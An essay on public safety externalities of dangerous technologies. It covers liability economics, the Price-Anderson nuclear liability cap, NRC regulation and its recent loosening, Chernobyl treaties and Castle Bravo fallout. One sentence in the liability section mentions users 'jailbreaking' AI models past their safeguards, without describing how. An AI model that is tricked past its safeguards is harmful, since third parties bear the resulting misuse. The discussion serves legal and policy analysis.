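# Public safety externalities in the governance of dangerous technologies

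## Who bears the harm when a dangerous technology is developed

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and that the person deciding neither pays for nor is paid for. A public safety externality is one that endangers those people's lives, health or property. Dangerous technologies create such externalities on a large scale. An accident at a nuclear power station can force the evacuation of towns whose residents never bought its electricity, and research into how to make a virus spread more easily may help attackers as well as vaccine makers. Governments have dealt with this problem, with uneven results, in nuclear energy, nuclear weapons, pathogen research and cryptography, and they now face it in artificial intelligence (AI).

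Economists describe the problem as a gap between private and social cost. The private cost of a project is what the developer pays, such as wages, materials, insurance and court-ordered damages. The social cost is the private cost plus the uncompensated harm to everyone else. A developer that considers only private cost will run too many risks and spend too little on reducing them, even if its managers are honest and competent. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, described the position of AI companies as "privatized profits but socialized harms". Internalising an externality means closing the gap, so that the developer pays for the harm or has to act as if it did.

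How easily anyone can correct a safety externality depends on who causes the harm and who suffers it. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) distinguishes commons catastrophes, in which a group harms itself, from external catastrophes, in which the people harmed had little or no part in creating the danger. Its main example of a commons catastrophe is climate change. Its example of an external catastrophe is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where BP was in charge and could have insisted on, and paid for, more careful work by its contractors. Most dangerous technologies start out looking like the oil spill, with a few developers endangering a large public, but they do not always keep that pattern.

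### Harm from failure and harm from success

Harm from failure occurs when a technology goes wrong and hurts outsiders, typically through contamination, as when a reactor releases radioactive material or a virus escapes from a laboratory. A technology that works can also hurt outsiders, because it can be copied, stolen or misused. This harm from success typically takes the form of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines do-it-yourself biology tools that, without malfunctioning, would let anybody with basic training kill millions.

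Contamination can usually be traced to a known operator, though the evidence can be weak. If cancer appears near a polluting factory, some cases will have other causes, and a court may be unable to tell which. This matters because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states, nobody can internalise an externality without tracing it to an actor.

When a dangerous technology has proliferated, tracing the harm may be of little use even if it succeeds, because it leads to the person who released the virus or ran the cyberattack rather than to the developer. That person may be poor, dead, abroad or in the service of a foreign state. The developer may have done nothing a court would consider wrong, and can also argue that a third party's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between developer and victim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this defence for cases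 where a user "jailbreaks" an AI model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The paper proposes allowing the defence only when the jailbreak is sophisticated, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them.

Some AI bills, including California's SB 1047, would have made developers liable when their customers' misuse harms third parties. But as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, these proposals rest on negligence, so a developer that met the required standard of care would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss, however large.

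The two kinds of harm also develop differently over time. An operator can shut down a leaking plant, but a working method can't be withdrawn once it is out, and the number of people able to use it tends to grow. At first only a handful of parties are responsible, but later thousands of people could cause the harm. By then the developer, the one party with money and a known address, is several steps removed from the damage.

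### What liability does when it works

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the standard analysis of how the law can make injurers take account of victims. In the simple model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), an injurer spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*.

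Under strict liability, the injurer pays *h* after every accident it causes, whether or not it was careless. Its own expected cost is therefore also *x + p(x)h*, and it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at the level best for society, the injurer meets it to avoid liability.

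Negligence and strict liability both produce the right amount of care, but they differ in how much of the activity goes on. Even a careful injurer creates some risk, and under negligence it doesn't pay for the harm that results, so it engages in the activity too much. Shavell notes that the same problem arises with any behaviour that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. This is a serious gap for dangerous technologies, because the decision that matters most to outsiders is often whether to develop the technology at all, and a negligence rule barely affects that decision. Strict liability does affect it, but in practice the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

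### A firm that cannot pay

This assumes the injurer can pay. Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets is developing a technology that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. A safety measure costing $1 billion would cut the chance to 0.5%. Strict liability applies, and the victims would certainly sue and win.

| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
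| Expected harm to outsiders | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected payment by the firm | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |

Suppose a firm with $50 billion is developing a technology that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $1 billion safety measure would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 billion. But the firm can lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $250 million, and it declines to pay for it.

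This is the judgment-proof problem. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause, and liability then deters it too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the smaller example of a person with $30,000, who treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Injurers disregard any liability beyond their assets. The firm in the example would gain nothing from a measure that halved the disaster from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

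The firm would need assets of more than $200 billion before the $1 billion measure paid for itself under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that required the measure, $100 billion would be enough, because taking the measure would eliminate the firm's expected liability rather than halve it. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives injurers who are short of assets a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. A firm with $50 billion would still ignore the measure under both rules.

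Lack of assets also distorts the decision to undertake a project at all. If the project brings in $2 billion of profit and no other benefit, the firm will proceed because it expects to pay only $500 million. But the expected harm is $10 billion, so society is $8 billion worse off in expectation. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with assets of only $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

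The firm also will not choose to insure itself for the full amount, because 95% of the fair premium on a $1 trillion policy would cover losses that the firm would not have to bear if it were uninsured.

The example is stark because it considers only financial motives. Managers may also care about strangers, and they certainly want to avoid prison and protect their reputations. But the strength of these motives has no fixed relation to the size of the harm.

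### Liability or advance regulation

The main alternative to liability is regulation that applies before harm occurs, such as licences, tests and safety standards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between the two.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who is better informed. If the developer understands the risk, and the cost of reducing it, better than any official does, liability has the advantage because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A regulator with poor information will require the wrong precautions. Regulation can have the advantage where a public authority has seen evidence that individual firms have not.

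The $50 billion firm illustrates why ability to pay matters. A safety standard binds rich and poor firms equally.

Injurers may also escape suit, either because victims don't know what hurt them or because the harm is spread so thinly that no one finds it worth going to court. In theory, judges can correct for this by raising damages, for example by doubling them if injurers pay only half the time. But a firm that cannot pay $1 trillion cannot pay $2 trillion either, so this correction fails where the harm is largest.

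Finally, liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors must be paid every year. But the lawsuits that do occur are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar that reaches a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

Shavell concludes from these considerations that the existing division of labour is broadly sensible, with liability governing ordinary accidents and regulation directly constraining major hazards to health and the environment. Developers of dangerous technologies are poorly placed to pay for the harm they could cause, and often they are unlikely to be sued for it. Liability alone therefore looks inadequate, but so does regulation alone, because these technologies tend to be new and the officials who write the standards may know less than the engineers who have to follow them.

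Shavell (1983) argues for combining liability and regulation in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The model assumes a regulator who cannot tell more dangerous firms from less dangerous ones and so has to set a single standard. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it requires too many precautions of the safest firms and too few of the most dangerous. If firms are also liable for harm, the more dangerous ones voluntarily exceed the standard because they have more to lose in court. The regulator can then relax the standard for all firms without giving up much safety.

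Liability adds nothing to regulation if firms' assets or their chance of being sued are so low that no firm does more than the standard requires. Its effect on the same company can therefore depend on the size of the accident. The $50 billion firm could pay in full for an accident costing $10 billion, and the prospect of paying will make it careful. Liability does very little to prevent the trillion-dollar disaster, so preventing it depends almost entirely on regulation.

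Regulation also leaves a gap, because a firm that complies with every rule still pays nothing for the risk that remains. As under negligence, it therefore has too strong an incentive to continue the activity. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer to shift much of the responsibility for safety from regulators to the parties that create the risk, through stronger financial liability. That is attractive for an oil company with large assets, but for harms many times larger than any developer's assets, it would first require another source of money to cover the damage.

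### Other instruments

Several other instruments attack the same gap between private and social cost:

- A corrective tax charges the developer for the expected harm of its activity, whether or not the harm occurs.
- Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the developer's own and turns the risk into a yearly premium.
- Licensing forbids an activity to anyone without permission, which the authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw.
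- Secrecy keeps a working method away from people who might copy or misuse it.
- State ownership moves the decision from a company to a government, which has wider duties than earning a profit.
- Treaties commit governments to common limits on dangers that cross borders.

In the worked example, a corrective tax would lead the firm to buy the safety measure, because it would owe $10 billion without the measure and $5 billion with it, and it can pay either sum. But whoever sets the tax has to know that the risk is 1% without the measure and 0.5% with it. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, prefers liability for this reason, since a court needs to measure only the harm that has happened. He would use a tax only to make up for injurers who escape suit.

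Regulation is harder still when developers and society disagree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even for AI developers that could not pay in full for the harm they caused, so long as testing was cheap. A later version of the paper (2026) reaches a different answer. It assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Taxes on expected or actual harm then work poorly, because a developer that thinks disaster nearly impossible will largely ignore a tax on disasters, and the regulator does not know how far to raise the rate. Two-stage approval works better in the model. The regulator first either allows release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, and after the trial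 decides between wider release and withdrawal. The trial is valuable because the developer can still withdraw the product. Withdrawal works for many failures but less well for proliferation, since a thief or copyist may need only the trial version.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If it can, and sets the premium accordingly, the premium acts like a tax. Proposals to put a price on risky pathogen research rely on the same idea. If the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance may make matters worse. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, the utility would have $200 million to lose, but with the policy it may skip inspections and staff training that the insurer never sees. Requiring firms to hold large assets avoids this problem, but it shuts out firms that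 could afford the expected harm and lack only the cash for the worst case.

An insurer must also be willing to sell the policy. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI mishaps seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

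Secrecy and state ownership can remove overseers as well as competitors. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Bostrom also calculates that an AI project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. Nationalising a dangerous technology may therefore protect the developer's neighbours but leave foreigners exposed, with no vote and probably no court to turn to.

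### Benefits to outsiders and the victims of delay

Safety is a positive externality, because when a developer makes its technology safer, or discovers how others can, most of the people who benefit are not its customers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare AI safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease: one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can be excluded. The company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only a fraction of the benefit. Companies and countries are also tempted to wait for others to do the work, especially when developers are racing each other. Penalties for harm only partly solve this problem, since a firm facing perfect liability would make its own product safe but still have little reason to give its methods away.

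The technology may also bring large benefits to outsiders, in which case delaying it harms them. People may breathe coal smoke for more years because a reactor never opens, and a drug that arrives five years late will be too late for some patients. The harm to these people is as real as the harm from an accident, but they are much harder to identify, and they cannot sue the regulator who caused the delay. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements for AI should not unduly hold back its use against poverty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think it will often be wrong to ban a source of catastrophe such as deepwater drilling, even where a ban is possible. They would reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost more than it is worth, but they admit that the probabilities of rare disasters are very hard to assess.

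The same reasoning limits how much of the harm from success a developer ought to pay for. Copying a dual-use technology, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends, spreads its benefits as well as its dangers. If the law charges the developer for every later misuse but gives it no credit for later benefits, some projects that would have left the world better off will never start. But a developer that is charged for nothing has no reason to think about who else will use what it makes.

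## Reactor accidents and capped liability in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States, but they held back because a serious accident could bankrupt them. Private insurance could not cover a loss of that size, as LexPlug's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* recounts. Insurers also had no history of reactor accidents from which to calculate a premium.

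Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an estimate of how large the loss might be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated civilian reactors and also ran the country's nuclear weapon tests, provided it. The 1957 report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, is usually called by its report number, WASH-740. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, small by today's standards, 30 miles upwind of a major city. They assumed that its cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

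The AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but it based this on a poll of experts. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, a 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. Insurers need estimates of both the harm and its probability, and the AEC had a figure for the harm but no reliable one for the probability.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in the same year as the first study. Under the original scheme, which EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* summarises, a reactor's owner bought a limited amount of private insurance. The federal government gave an indemnity, a promise to pay for damage above that amount, up to a total of $560 million. Victims could not claim compensation from anyone for damage above that total, which was 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

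Congress later made it easier for victims to collect compensation by requiring owners to waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Act therefore combines something close to strict liability with a cap on what the owner can owe.

### Who would pay today

Congress has moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1978, according to a court opinion that Leagle reproduces, the owners of 63 nuclear plants would have paid $315 million toward a $560 million accident, private insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. For large reactors, the industry now pays everything up to the cap.

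The table applies the current rules to an accident that does $20 billion of damage to the public. The limits come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at $158.0 million per reactor |
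| Next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Last $3.7 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

Every site must carry the $500 million policy. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation from the AEC in 1975. Owners pay toward the larger sum only after damages from an accident at any site in the country exceed that site's policy. The law limits these "retrospective premiums" to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

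Accident victims would have few other sources of compensation, because ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If damages exceed the cap of about $16.3 billion, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Price-Anderson Act names no source for the money. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065, for newly licensed reactors; existing reactors keep their protection for as long as they operate. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear objected in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* (2024) that the extension was advancing without a public hearing.

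Reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity are still covered by something like the 1957 arrangement. Their owners owe no retrospective premiums. They buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for damage above that, up to the old limit of $560 million. Several companies hope to build reactors of this size, so the taxpayers' share could grow again.

By the estimates cited here, an accident in the United States as costly as the one at Fukushima, Japan, would exhaust the American compensation fund. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to three Fukushima reactors that had shut down correctly after an earthquake. Their fuel was still producing heat, and without cooling it melted. About 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, more than five times the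 American cap for one reactor. It calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, starts from the Japanese government's estimate of cleanup costs and puts Japan's liabilities at more than 15 times the American pool.

### Whether the cap weakens care

In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes describe two effects of a liability cap. It makes nuclear power artificially cheap, so companies build too many reactors. It also gives owners less reason to prevent an accident or keep one from getting worse, much as a lack of assets would.

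In the American system, though, the incentive weakens long before damage reaches the cap. After the first $500 million, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as every other owner. If it has only one reactor, it owes about 1% of the additional damage, and the rest of the industry owes the remainder. In the $20 billion accident above, it would pay $166 million. Sharing the cost makes compensation more certain, but it gives each owner little financial reason to do more than the others to prevent harm to outsiders.

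An accident can also destroy the owner's reactor, worth billions of dollars, and leave a contaminated site to clean up. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for that cleanup, a rule it added after the Three Mile Island accident because it feared that owners might be unable to pay. These losses give an owner a strong reason to avoid meltdowns, but they don't grow with the number of people living downwind.

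In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated that the liability cap gave owners a subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year when it was set at $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988. They fitted a curve to the premium that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. The curve gives *f(q)*, the yearly probability density of an accident that does damage *q*. The expected damage above a cap *C* is the integral of *(q − C)f(q)* over all *q* greater than *C*, and the subsidy is roughly what it would cost to insure that damage.

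In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) identified a mistake in the calculation. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the policy covered only accidents whose total damage was below $160 million, but it paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident. The premium therefore had to match the expected value, across all accidents, of the damage *q* or $160 million, whichever was smaller. Because part of the premium covered catastrophes, less of it was attributable to smaller accidents, and the corrected curve implied less expected damage. The estimated subsidy fell to $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

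For the 103 reactors that the scheme covered in 2002, the two later figures imply total subsidies of about $2.3 billion and $240 million a year. Heyes, who had helped to produce one of these estimates, called both "at best, unreliable" in the magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and charge accordingly, and Heyes doubted that anyone knows them. Estimates vary widely with the assumptions used. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes tried ten sets of expert assumptions for one reactor in Ontario, Canada, the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

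Both estimates assume that owners would insure themselves in full without the cap. Without Price-Anderson, an owner would more likely buy what insurance it could and be unable to pay claims much larger than its coverage. In an article quoted in Atomic Insights' pro-nuclear blog post *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "Subsidy"*, Rothwell later concluded that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy. On this view, victims are better off with the shared fund than with a claim against a bankrupt utility. That is a good reason to think that abolishing the cap would not, by itself, do much for safety. Japanese law put no ceiling on the operator's liability, and the government still had to step in after Fukushima. But the argument doesn't show that owners pay for the risk they create.

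Heyes also argued that if the subsidy were small, the industry's lobbyists would hardly spend so much time and money on renewing the Act. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since investors may refuse to accept even a remote chance of ruin. Even a large subsidy would not prove that the policy is a bad one. In most of the Canadian scenarios the cap was worth less than 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a 1992 estimate put the uncompensated harm from Ontario's coal plants at 3.5 cents. If nuclear power replaces coal, outsiders may gain even though they bear some of the accident risk.

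Residents near two reactors that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued over the liability cap, and in 1977 a federal district court ruled in their favor. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the judge found that the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens.

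The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), ruling that the cap was constitutional without deciding whether it was good policy. The Court held that the cap only had to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and that encouraging private companies to develop nuclear energy was one. It also considered the Act a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, because the Act gave victims an assured fund and removed most of the owners' defences, and Congress had promised to act if the fund ran out.

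### Licensing and its limits

The district court had also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the cap did not relax the licensing process and that a utility would itself suffer heavily in an accident. Defenders of Price-Anderson still rely on this reasoning. They argue that an owner may have a financial reason to neglect safety, but cannot do so if inspectors are watching and can shut the plant.

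The reply is sound and fits Shavell's case for regulating major hazards directly, but it means that safety depends heavily on the quality of the regulator. American law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC may impose requirements beyond that level if their benefits exceed their costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In principle, this test makes the NRC count the harm to outsiders that an owner with capped liability can ignore. But the test requires an estimate of the probability of rare disasters, and the attempts to measure the subsidy failed because that probability is hard to estimate.

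The NRC's response to Fukushima shows how the test works in practice. In March 2012 the NRC ordered all reactor operators to prepare for floods and earthquakes worse than the plants' designers had anticipated, and required stronger pressure vents at plants resembling Fukushima. In 2015 the commissioners decided not to require filters on the vents, which the industry had opposed as too expensive. Their final rule in 2019 also dropped a proposal that emergency equipment withstand floods and earthquakes as severe as the new estimates. The majority said the proposal did not meet the cost-benefit standard.

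Licences also cannot dictate everything a reactor owner does. In the court case over Canada's liability cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that Ontario's utility had discretion over safety even under regulation, and looked for alternatives to spending more on safety. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of leaving significant safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years. Heyes was also sceptical of leaving safety to regulators.

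### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a licensed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance worked well. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually spent about $71 million on claims and litigation. This was the largest payout in the history of the Price-Anderson Act, but it was well within the site's own insurance coverage.

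Safety management had worked much less well. Joseph Rees, who conducted more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, his book on the accident's aftermath, described safety practices before the accident as appalling. He credits much of the later improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. It also uses embarrassment, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year at which chief executives see their plants ranked from best to worst.

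The book's title refers to the fact that any reactor owner could suffer for another's mistake, partly because of retrospective premiums. A company with 20 reactors could now owe $3.3 billion for an accident at a plant it has never managed, so it has reason to worry about the weakest operator in the country. Some proposals would create similar pools for AI developers.

However, these payments were probably not the main reason for founding INPO. In 1979 they came to only about $5 million per reactor. Owners had more to fear from the public and the regulator, who might respond to another meltdown by closing or restricting every plant, including the well-run ones. Today's much larger premiums add to a motive that already existed.

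Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC reformed its own rules at the same time, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes, and no American plants were outside both systems for comparison. No American accident has exceeded the site's own insurance, but that was also true before INPO existed, and severe accidents are too rare for the record to prove much. INPO also had the unusual advantages of a small membership, similar reactors across its members, and the backing of a regulator that could close their plants.

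### Chernobyl and harm across borders

American insurance and peer pressure did not help people exposed to a reactor in another country. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and caught fire, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The delay left neighbouring governments less time to warn people and check food.

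In September 1986 governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to promptly tell affected states, directly or through the IAEA, about an accident whose radioactive release may cross into another country and matter for safety there. The country must give the time and place of the accident and the information others need to protect themselves. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets countries request experts and equipment. Other members must answer a request quickly but may refuse it.

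Neither treaty requires the responsible country to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union paid its neighbours nothing. Governments agreed to share information soon after Chernobyl, but they were much slower to share costs. They tried to fill part of this gap with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which they adopted in 1997 and which took effect only in 2015. Members must have a national compensation scheme and contribute to an international supplement. For an accident in the United States, the supplement is currently worth up to about $57 million, according to the NRC. That is less than 0.1% of the reported damage from Fukushima.

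### Changes to reactor regulation since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order set deadlines of 18 months for licensing a new reactor and 12 months for extending the life of an old one. The order also pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. It justified these changes by citing the harm done by delay, noting that the government had authorised the construction of 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since.

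The most disputed change concerns radiation doses. Under a principle called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), operators must keep doses below fixed limits and reduce them further where they reasonably can. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that the principle rests on a model in which any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The model is very hard to confirm or refute at low doses because researchers can't easily separate cancers caused by radiation from the many with other causes.

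In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and rely on specific dose limits. It expects the change to save money while keeping exposure within safe limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that workers and the public could receive higher doses. Economic reasoning supports the objection on one point, because an operator that already meets a fixed limit has no regulatory reason to reduce the dose further, even when doing so would be cheap. How much harm would follow depends on the disputed model.

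Other changes affect who checks an application and for how long. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for new designs that relies more heavily on calculated accident probabilities (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from military and Department of Energy reactors, though it says it will still review each design independently. A November 3 rule set strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders contest a licence (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Two weeks later the NRC published a rule confining its expert safety committee largely to "novel or noteworthy" issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

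Some of these changes may reduce delay without removing any protection. A regulator can finish a review sooner by not repeating work, and supporters in Congress say the reforms eliminate unnecessary obstacles. The loss of staff is harder to defend this way. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warns that the agency is losing its most experienced people and will replace them with "interns and fellows". Critics in Congress also point to the removal of a Democratic commissioner without cause and to a requirement that the White House budget office approve the NRC's rules. Congress had separated the NRC from the government's promotion of nuclear power to keep safety decisions independent.

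It is too early to tell whether reactors will become less safe, because almost none of the plants licensed under the new rules have started operating. But the liability cap has not changed to compensate for lighter regulation. The Supreme Court accepted the cap partly because it expected strict licensing to keep owners careful. Congress has now extended the cap until 2065, while the NRC is loosening licensing.

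## Radioactive fallout from nuclear weapon tests

Between 1945 and 1980, five governments set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the open air. They produced fallout, radioactive debris that drifts away and settles on land and water, and much of it came down in other countries. A government that tests its own nuclear weapons doesn't need the licence and insurance that reactor owners in the United States need, and it can often prevent the people it injures from suing.

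### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Bomb designers first considered a danger to the whole world in the summer of 1942, when a group of physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. The danger turned out not to exist, but at the time Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior scientist in the project, about it.

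Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation that Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946, a year after the first test, of whether nitrogen fusion could spread through the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. But hot air also loses energy, mainly as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The physicists defined a safety factor, the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. The reaction can spread only if this factor falls below 1.

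Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately assumed that fusion happens very easily and that all the energy stays where it is released. Even then the factor fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, while a real explosion heats the air to a few million degrees. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, had already concluded during the war that the danger was negligible.

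According to a 1959 magazine article, Compton was willing to proceed if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe called this story nonsense, as Nautilus reports, and said that ignition was "simply impossible". If Compton did apply such a threshold, it was less cautious than it sounds, because in a world of about 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, most outside the United States.

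A handful of scientists judged in secret that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and no outside expert checked their work. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) argues that one country, let alone a few of its physicists, should not have decided for humanity that the checking was thorough enough. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the analysis independently, even in wartime. Ord also doubts the calculation's reliability because the same laboratory later made a large error about the Castle Bravo bomb. That comparison is weaker, because the Bravo figure was a best estimate, whereas the scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger in the ignition calculation and still found a margin of safety. In the early 1950s, measurements from an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that nitrogen was even harder to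 fuse than Teller's group had assumed.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The designers of this test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 5 megatons according to Ord, or 6 according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

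The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the reaction. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than the lithium-6.

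The excess yield made the contamination worse, but it was not the main reason fallout reached inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) conclude in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that a bomb of the planned size would also have spread fallout over Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles away. They give more weight to the test's location. Bravo exploded over a reef, and the fireball sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, which became coated with radioactive material and soon fell back.

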